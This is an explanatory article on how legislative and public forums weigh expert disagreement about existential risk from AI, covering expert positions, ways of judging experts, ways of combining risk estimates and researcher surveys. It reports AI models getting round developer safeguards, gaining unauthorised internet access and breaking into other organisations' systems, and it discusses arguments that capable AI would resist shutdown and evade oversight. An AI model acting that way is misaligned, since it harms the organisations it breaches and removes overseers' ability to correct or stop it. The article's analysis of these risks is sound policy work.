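# How Public and Legislative Forums Handle Expert Disagreement About Existential Risk from AI

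## The dispute and the forums that hear it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the systems they study could end human civilisation. Some of the best-known people in the field think human extinction is a real possibility within decades. Others who are similarly prominent think the idea is far-fetched, or that it distracts from harm AI companies are already doing. Companies keep building more capable systems, so governments have to decide what to do, if anything, before the experts agree. Legislators and citizens hear the two sides in public hearings, committee inquiries, closed briefings, expert panels, staged debates and citizens' assemblies.

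### What the terms mean

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which describes an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable did not mean acceptable. The second half of the definition matters for AI because people might survive but permanently lose any say over their own future.

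Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. The Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's people, was a catastrophe in this sense, and an AI-assisted biological attack could be another. A legislator can support rules against such an attack without holding any view on extinction.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, a summary of the main international scientific review, says this could arise if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and that experts differ widely on how likely it is. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described how an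 internal model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, after which OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models. This was not loss of control, because the developer could still step in, but officials worry about the trend in capabilities. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that in November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The letter said the institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

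A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, though speakers use the word differently. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who once forecast AI progress for OpenAI, spoke of systems "better than the best humans at everything", and faster and cheaper as well. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report, applies the word to models that merely exceed human-level intelligence. President Donald Trump uses it as another name for AI in general, a usage that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* sets aside before explaining a warning from Meta's chief AI officer. The definition matters in legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligent systems, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*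 (2026), and a ban on all systems above human level would cover much more than a ban on systems that beat everyone at everything.

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The event and the time span vary with the speaker, so two people can sound further apart than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within the next three decades at 10–20%. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) takes this figure as its starting point. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", as WPXI reported. Amodei's figure is higher, but it covers any very bad outcome and has no deadline, while Hinton's covers only extinction within three decades. A person could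 agree with both by giving a 15% chance to extinction in that period and a further 10% to other disasters, such as a lasting dictatorship that AI keeps in power.

The time span alone can account for a large gap. A 15% risk over thirty years, if it were the same every year, would come to a little over half a percent annually. Over a century the same annual risk adds up to about 42%. (There is no particular reason to think the risk would stay constant; the sum only illustrates how much a missing date can hide.)

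A probability may also depend on a condition. In a November 2026 essay quoted by Lotz, Amodei argued that the risks depend heavily on what developers and governments do, and that good choices could make them "very small". Two witnesses are answering different questions if one estimates the risk on the present course and the other estimates it for a well-regulated future. The difference between those two figures matters to lawmakers because it is the part of the risk that a law might remove.

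### The main positions

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most prominent scientists who regard extinction as a serious prospect. Their side argues, roughly, that companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and that nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system goals that fit human interests. On this view, a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. If it is also more capable than the people overseeing it, it may succeed. On the lack of a reliable method, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long associated with this argument, said of superintelligence in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that "we don't know how to do that safely".

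Hinton came to the view late. He told Gerrit De Vynck of the Washington Post, in *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley*, that he had changed his mind after asking the newest models complex questions and concluding that they had to understand him to answer. He had once expected smarter-than-human AI in 30 to 100 years, but by May 2023 his estimate was five to 20.

That same month Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that did more than any other document to bring the subject into politics. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk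 of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion. The statement contains no probability, date or proposal for a law, which helps explain how company heads and people alarmed by those companies could both sign it. It is good evidence that eminent people took the danger seriously in 2023, but not of how large they thought the danger was.

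Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio in 2018 and thinks the takeover scenario implausible. He disputes the claim that AI would resist shutdown, arguing that even a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. The usual reply is that a machine could resist shutdown without such a desire, because staying switched on is useful for almost any purpose. LeCun sees a larger danger in "capture and centralized control of AI" because, as he says in TVW's report, AI will stand between people and nearly all the information they receive. Sara Hooker, another sceptic, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, told De Vynck that technological risk usually shifts gradually and grows out of existing limitations, which would give people time to notice and respond.

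Sceptics also question the authority of those who warn about AI. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes a Washington Post editorial arguing that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge" of machines that do not yet exist. (The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI lab.) The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who confidently rules out human extinction from AI.

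Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models of theirs had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These incidents make it hard to argue that AI systems stay where their developers put them, but they do not show whether people could still stop a far more capable system.

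A separate group of researchers wants people to focus on present harms and corporate power. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote a paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", programs that predict likely words without understanding them, and documented their racist and sexist output. Gebru says Google, her employer, suppressed the paper and fired her after she spoke out. In 2023 more than 27,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The four researchers replied in a letter, reported by De Vynck, that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and asked for scrutiny of companies that were centralising power and deepening inequality.

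Their position combines a claim about probability with a claim about attention, and a person can hold one without the other. Somebody might give extinction a 5% chance and still think that talk of it crowds out work on discrimination or surveillance, or leads to rules that only the largest companies can afford to meet. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) identify the likelihood of uncontrollable AI agents as one of the root differences between two stereotyped camps, which they label "ethics" and "alignment". In this debate, such a question is called a crux, because changing one's mind about it would change one's overall view of the risk. Bristow and colleagues trace other differences to values, as one camp tends to favor protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other tends to put first those who already carry the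 heaviest burdens. The two camps still share a good deal, including distrust of the companies' commitment to safety and support for many of the same regulations. The paper also warns against sorting everyone into these camps, since people disagree on many other questions, such as whether freely downloadable models are dangerous or whether anyone can steer the technology at all.

The heads of the AI companies fit neither camp well, so anyone who invites "both sides" to a forum has to decide where to place them. Amodei, for example, accepts that the danger is grave but continues to build AI. He wrote in the November essay that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He wants the industry to slow down instead, as KTVU reported.

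### What each forum can do

A legislative hearing has legal force. Committees of the US Congress can subpoena witnesses and documents and put witnesses under oath, and lying to them is a crime. Witnesses normally submit a long written statement, give a short spoken one, and then answer members' questions, all on the public record. Kokotajlo had five minutes to speak before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 and also filed a fuller written statement. A hearing can also put on record that nobody has an answer. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, four large AI companies could not say how big the risk is, according to Gioino (2026) in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. But a hearing need not lead to any finding, and members can leave contradictions between witnesses unresolved.

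Members of a committee must put their findings in writing at the end of an inquiry. Select committees of the British House of Commons can send for people and papers, invite written evidence and publish a report, to which the government by convention replies. The business committee began an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October 2026. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, put their evidence directly to representatives of four AI companies, and then questioned officials. Five weeks later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out ten gaps in British safeguards, with footnotes citing numbered answers in the oral evidence. The committee's eleven members, from three parties, concluded that the government,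 accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept, and that scientists should inform those decisions. The committee can recommend a law and follow up with ministers, but it cannot enact the law itself.

Closed briefings give up the public record so that speakers can be candid or discuss secret material. Sanders arranged a private one-hour session for senators on 16 September 2026 with Hinton, the AI-safety campaigner Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated one of that summer's break-ins. No AI company was on the list. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023, where technology executives said what rules they could accept, and suggests that privacy reduces the pressure to perform for cameras. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking what speakers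 claim. A classified briefing can cover material that may not be discussed in any public forum. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded one on the testing of advanced models and on AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

An expert panel works mainly on paper. The largest in this field produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel, while more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Such a panel can set out evidence and dissent at a length no hearing allows,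 but it leaves the choice of policy to others. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

Staged debates have no official standing. An organiser picks a motion, finds speakers for and against, gives them equal time and often polls the audience before and after. Opponents can question each other directly, which witnesses at a hearing seldom do. But equal time can create a false balance, the impression that experts or evidence support two positions equally when they do not.

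In a citizens' assembly, members of the public take the role that legislators have on a committee. Organisers choose participants by lot so that the group mirrors the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members hear evidence, deliberate, often over several days, and make recommendations. Assemblies are one kind of mini-public, as are citizens' juries and deliberative polls. Assembly members do not face re-election, and they have more time for the issue than most legislators do. However, they normally cannot compel a company to give evidence, they depend on the organisers to choose the experts, and governments can usually ignore their recommendations.

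### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

- 30 May 2023: Hinton, Bengio and company heads sign the extinction statement.
- Autumn 2023: the Senate opens its AI Insight Forums; governments meet at Bletchley Park.
- 2025: the first International AI Safety Report appears. A second follows in February 2026.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI announces that its AI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, KTVU reported.
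- 12 September: Amodei urges companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk agree within hours, according to The Straits Times.
- 30 September: Kokotajlo testifies to a Senate subcommittee.
- 13 October: the Commons business committee opens its inquiry. It reports on 18 November.
- 30 November: Anthropic delays training its next model until at least January, Lotz reported. Burnham reads MPs the AI Security Institute's warning.
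- 2 December: Sanders calls AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, according to Common Dreams.
- Early December: Democrats prepare to take over Congress in January, with no consensus yet on what a federal AI law should contain, WPXI reported.

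## How non-experts can decide when experts disagree

A senator who hears Hinton and LeCun on the same afternoon hears two winners of the same prize reach opposite conclusions. She doesn't know enough about how AI systems behave to judge for herself who is right. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson in this position can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He thought this was sometimes possible, whereas his fellow philosopher John Hardwig had described such trust as blind.

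Part of the difficulty is that "expert" can mean two things. In Goldman's strong sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about a field and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Hinton and LeCun disagree about extinction risk, so they can hardly both be experts on it in this sense, and nobody can yet show which of them is wrong. In Goldman's weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence thoroughly and knows how other researchers interpret it. Both men clearly meet this standard, and a committee can establish little more than that before it invites them.

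### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to decide which expert to believe: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, interests and track record.

Laypeople find it hard to judge experts' arguments directly because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. But a listener who cannot judge the rebuttals can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves those rebuttals unanswered, which is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too.

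Much of the argument over AI uses ordinary language, which can make it look easier to judge than it is. Anyone can follow the claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, but whether the claim holds for systems that companies train with today's methods is an esoteric question. A committee can still ask LeCun's side to answer that claim and Hinton's side to answer Hooker's point that technological risks usually shift gradually, and see who has a reply. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes a 2013 book of essays on superintelligence that printed a critic's short rebuttal after each essay. The rebuttals give a reader half of Goldman's test, and the other half is whether the essayist can answer the critic.

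Counting the experts on each side works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of being alarmed if AI is dangerous and a 40% chance if it is not. Learning that this expert is alarmed doubles the odds of danger, because 80 divided by 40 is 2. A listener who thought danger was 50% likely would now think it 67% likely. Learning that a second, equally reliable expert became alarmed independently would double the odds again, raising the listener's estimate to 80%.

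Now suppose instead that the newcomer echoes the original expert 90% of the time, whether the original is right or wrong. The ratio is 90 divided by 90, and the listener stays at 67%. Goldman's name for such a person is a "non-discriminating reflector", and a thousand of them would add nothing. For expert Y's belief in a hypothesis H to add anything to expert X's, the listener needs reason to think that

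P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

People in one field read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so a hundred signatures on an open letter about AI carry less weight than a hundred separate investigations would. The signatures can still carry some weight, since Goldman says a partly independent route to a belief counts. Hinton, for example, changed his mind after questioning the newest models himself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, two Princeton researchers suspect that AI researchers share a strong bias. They argue that people often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who reinforce the belief. A shared outlook could equally make a group of sceptics complacent.

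The philosopher John Pollock questioned Goldman's view of numbers, suggesting to him that, without evidence to the contrary, a layperson may assume that experts' opinions are independent. Goldman replied that people in the same field very commonly share influences. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that dependent opinions are worthless as a general rule and says Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion can be informative if the follower is good at picking whom to follow, because that choice is evidence about the leader's reliability.

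In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered a field's methods and accepted findings. A Turing Award is evidence of brilliant work in computing, but not of skill at predicting how computing will affect the world. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* similarly argues that AI researchers in general work on particular problems and do not study where the whole field is heading or what would follow, but thinks they may still be the best experts available. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more pessimistic about experts of every kind, and cites evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, or than chance.

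Information about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson can reasonably trust an expert who has no reason to distort the truth over one who does.

It is hard to find anyone in the AI dispute without an interest in its outcome. Company heads profit from AI, campaign groups need donors who worry about it, and researchers who study present harms compete with both for attention. People do not even agree on whether companies gain more by playing the danger down or by playing it up. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* which claims that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case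 for regulation. Huw Price, a philosopher who once ran a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, treats most attacks on motive as noise that good procedures should filter out unless they bear on credibility. Knowing a speaker's interests is perhaps most useful for judging particular statements. A company gains little by admitting that it cannot say how large the risk is, so a committee has more reason to believe the admission.

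Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of all. In his example, only a specialist in 2000 could say whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A layperson who watches someone get many such predictions right can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person has real knowledge.

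Unlike an eclipse, extinction would leave nobody to check the forecasts, and survival would be only weak evidence for one forecaster over another. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% still expects an 80% chance of survival, while someone who puts it at 0.1% expects a 99.9% chance. A listener who initially trusted the two equally and survived the forecast period should favour the sceptic by only about 56 to 44.

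A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence of accuracy about existential risk. The Princeton researchers imagine two forecasters who always state the true probability of an event, except that one never goes below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if events of every likelihood were equally common, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. The researchers accept that scoring more ordinary predictions, such as when AI will pass some test, can reveal skill, but so far these scores have not settled whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject specialists did about equally well overall on 38 questions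 that had come due by mid-2025.

None of the five sources identifies which expert is right about extinction from AI. They can help a layperson discount an evasive witness or a list of people who merely repeat one another, and they may shift her confidence from 50–50 to, say, 60–40. Whether that shift matters depends on the decision she faces.

### Advocates, brokers and false balance

Experts also differ in what they try to do for the person who has to decide. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, political scientist Roger Pielke illustrates this with the example of a visitor who wants to know where to eat (recounted in a critical review in American Scientist, 2008). A "pure scientist" tells the visitor what a healthy diet contains. A "science arbiter" acts like a hotel concierge and answers whatever the visitor asks. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and an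 "honest broker" gives information on all the restaurants.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke distinguishes advocates, who want to reduce the available choices, often to one, from brokers, who want to clarify or add to them. He considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy but objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who pushes for a policy while claiming only to report the science. A witness who says the evidence requires a ban on superintelligence is a stealth advocate if the case for the ban depends on how much risk the witness thinks society should bear. So is a witness who calls the whole subject unscientific in order to prevent regulation.

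An honest broker on AI would set out a range of measures, such as outside testing, compulsory incident reports, licences for the largest models, a legal power to order a pause, and a ban. The broker would explain the benefits and drawbacks of each if Hinton is right and if LeCun is right. Pielke thinks committees do this best, because individuals have biases and seldom know everything relevant. The International AI Safety Report, which recommends no policies, is closer to arbitration.

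How far science can settle a question also depends on what people disagree about. Pielke (2007), in *Values*, contrasts two imaginary meetings. In one, a tornado is approaching and the group must decide whether to shelter in the basement. Everybody wants to live, so information about the storm more or less settles what to do. In the other, the group must decide whether to permit abortion in their community, and no measurement would bring the two sides together. Extinction from AI resembles the tornado in that almost nobody wants it, but no instrument can show whether it is coming. It also partly resembles the abortion case, because people give different weight to future generations, present injustice and the benefits they would give up.

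The American Scientist review objects that offering more options does not always help. In 1984, Britain's Warnock commission on embryo research proposed a single limit, allowing regulated research only on embryos up to 14 days old. By narrowing the options, the commission gave people with opposed values a limit they could accept. The review also notes that new knowledge can move a question from one of Pielke's meetings to the other. A committee on AI might therefore want brokers early, while the options are still unclear, and a negotiated proposal later.

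Widening the options does not require giving every opinion equal room. Giving each side one speaker creates a false balance if 19 in 20 specialists agree, so recognising false balance requires knowing how expert opinion is divided. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which urges a leading machine-learning conference to take on that work, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence built up over time. No such consensus exists on whether AI will cause extinction. Giving each side one speaker is therefore not obviously misleading on that question, and a panel of only worried scientists, or only sceptics, could mislead more.

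Some narrower questions are already settled. The companies have acknowledged that their models broke into other organisations' systems, so a debate on whether this happened would create false balance. A two-sided format can also leave out a position altogether, as it does when it groups the researchers who worry most about discrimination and corporate power with the "sceptics".

### From two probabilities to one decision

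Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.1%. Real forecasters have differed by as much. A legislator who cannot choose between the two experts might combine their estimates, and there is more than one way to do that.

The simple average of 20% and 0.1% is 10.05%. The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, or about 0.001. The square root of their product is about 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%. The simple average is more than six times as high.

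The average suits a listener who thinks one expert is right but has no idea which, because she then gives half her confidence to each figure. The geometric method treats the two figures as different readings of the same evidence and produces a compromise between them. If new evidence doubles both experts' odds, the combined odds also double, which is not generally true of the average. But the geometric method is very sensitive to confident sceptics. If the lower figure were one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric result would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%, while the average would stay at about 10%. The average has the opposite weakness, since no sceptic, however well informed, can bring it below half of the higher figure.

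Whether the choice of method matters depends on the policy. A measure is worth its cost C if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, r is the share of that risk the measure would remove, and L is the size of the loss. Take L as 100 and r as 0.1, so that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. A cheap measure with a cost of 0.05 is worth having if p is above 0.5%. An expensive one with a cost of 0.5 needs p above 5%.

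| Estimate | p | Highest cost worth paying | Cheap measure (0.05) | Expensive measure (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 20% | 2 | yes | yes |
| Average | 10.05% | 1.005 | yes | yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 0.16 | yes | no |
| Sceptical expert | 0.1% | 0.01 | no | no |

The legislator can adopt the cheap measure without deciding how to combine the experts' estimates. Whether to adopt the expensive one depends on how they are combined, so anyone who gives a committee a single combined figure without naming the method has made part of the committee's decision.

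Goldman's modest evidence is also useful here. If the legislator averages the two figures, weighted by how much she trusts each expert, the expensive measure passes as long as she gives the worried expert at least about a 25% chance of being right. The cheap measure needs only 2%. She only has to judge whether her confidence in the worried expert falls below those levels, not who is right. Adding more experts brings back the problem of independence. Three people who say 20% because they all trust the same colleague would raise the average to 15%, even though they add no evidence to what the colleague supplied.

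The inequality leaves out a good deal. Some experts may have no probability to contribute. A contributor to the forum discussion *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers hold views that a probability would represent well. The share r is as uncertain as p, and it could be negative. The Princeton researchers think restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, in which case a higher p is a reason against restrictions. A reader of their essay adds that p has no clear baseline, because companies normally make their systems more controllable as they build a product, and nobody can say what the risk would be if they didn't.

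### Price's low bar, precaution and its critics

Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar" to make this as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation." He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which the burden of proof depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one does so much harm, whereas a criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse.

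His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had argued for hours against the launch, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Experts had also disagreed about the shuttle's overall safety, by a wider margin than the two experts in the worked example. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the true risk at about one in 100. Shuttles flew 135 missions and two were lost, so the engineers were much closer. Repeated launches made it possible to check those estimates, but estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way because extinction can happen only once.

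Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude guide to the highest acceptable risk from AI. By that standard, even the sceptic's 0.1% risk is ten thousand times too high. He concludes that people who want to set the danger aside, including experts, carry the heavier burden of proof and should ask how likely they are to be mistaken. A forum might therefore give both sides equal time and still be right to expect a stronger case from the side that says there is nothing to worry about.

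This is a strong reason to investigate the risk, but it does not settle how much to give up to reduce it. The sceptic's 0.1% is far above Price's threshold but still too low to justify either measure in the table.

The precautionary principle is a related idea that governments have written into environmental agreements. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version still requires comparing costs with benefits. A stronger version forbids an activity until its promoters prove it safe, a standard that critics say almost nothing would meet. Delaying AI also has dangers, since it might postpone cures or leave the lead to a more reckless developer. A government that applied the strong version to every option, including delay, would have to reject them all.

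People can take precautions against a disaster without predicting it. The forum contributor who doubted that researchers have probabilities distinguishes conservative predictions from conservative decisions. A scientist who won't forecast a catastrophe without strong evidence can still want someone to guard against it.

The most troubling objection to this reasoning is that a large enough loss can justify anything. Suppose someone claims that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying a future worth 10 billion, on the scale that put L at 100. With r at 0.1, the formula would justify spending twice the price of the expensive measure to reduce that chance. Someone else could make up an equally tiny chance that stopping the project would destroy the same future, and the formula would justify the opposite. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's argument that even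 a slight chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". In the worked example, L is also finite and the combined estimates are above 1%, so the result does not depend on astronomical stakes. The Princeton researchers object more to the basis for the numbers than to their size. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable record or tested theory, so in their view an estimate of 10% is a feeling expressed as a number. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that officials have to work with rough, contested estimates whenever doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good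 answer when a decision is unavoidable, though the engineers could study how a physical seal behaved in the cold.

The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. The Princeton researchers put it on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, arguing that a liberal state should not do so on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Price puts it on whoever wants to dismiss the danger. A legislator could accept both views by treating weak evidence as enough to fund research and require tests, but asking for much stronger evidence before a ban.

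The essay recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. For example, better defences against cyberattacks might be worth their cost even if the risk were zero. The reader who commented on the essay replied that the risk could also be high, and that policies should be helpful on balance in that case too. A measure that everyone can accept may remove only a hundredth of the risk, which would lower it from 20% to 19.8% if the worried expert is right.

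## What surveys and forecasting studies show about the disagreement

Real experts differ by even more than the 20% and 0.1% in the worked example. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence indefinitely, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. The views of two famous people reveal little about a whole profession, but other researchers have polled thousands of AI specialists, had forecasters debate one another, and analyzed podcast guests' arguments to find where they diverge.

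### What AI researchers answer

The largest polls come from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led all four. They date from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her *FAQ* for AI Impacts. The questions have hardly changed between rounds (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the answers can show trends.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had all published in leading AI journals or conferences. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half answered 5% or less, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high figures.

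Other respondents got a slightly different question, and the differences matter.

| Cause and time span in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end or permanently disempower humanity, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet the median answer to the second question was twice as high. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. A gap between 5% and 10% in these surveys may be due only to the wording of the questions.

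Wording had an even larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Such dates also depend on the analyst's choices. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's three points and merge all the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

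AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech technology news report, the median probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%. The report cites 1,489 answers and a response rate of about 10%.

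The median's apparent doubling since 2023 probably overstates the change in opinion. People like to answer in round numbers, and if many choose 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers are also older than readers might assume from the publication date, since researchers gave them more than a year and a half before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

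People leave out details when they repeat the survey result. Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development continues. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and the 10% figure doesn't separate the two.

A low response rate matters if worried researchers are more likely to reply than unworried ones. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the risk at 10% or more. If the figure among respondents was 45%, and people who didn't respond were half as likely to hold that view, the share among everyone invited would be about 26%. Grace and her colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which suggests the sample was reasonably balanced between, say, junior and senior researchers. But the worried members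 of each group may still have been more likely to answer.

Still, a survey with a 10% response rate is much better than a collection of volunteers. Palisade Research, an AI-safety non-profit, published interviews in 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of those companies, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade had approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviewees' reasons are worth hearing, but their estimates are weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

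In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. The models are an example of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, and a committee that counted their answers alongside the researchers' would count the researchers' views twice.

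### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

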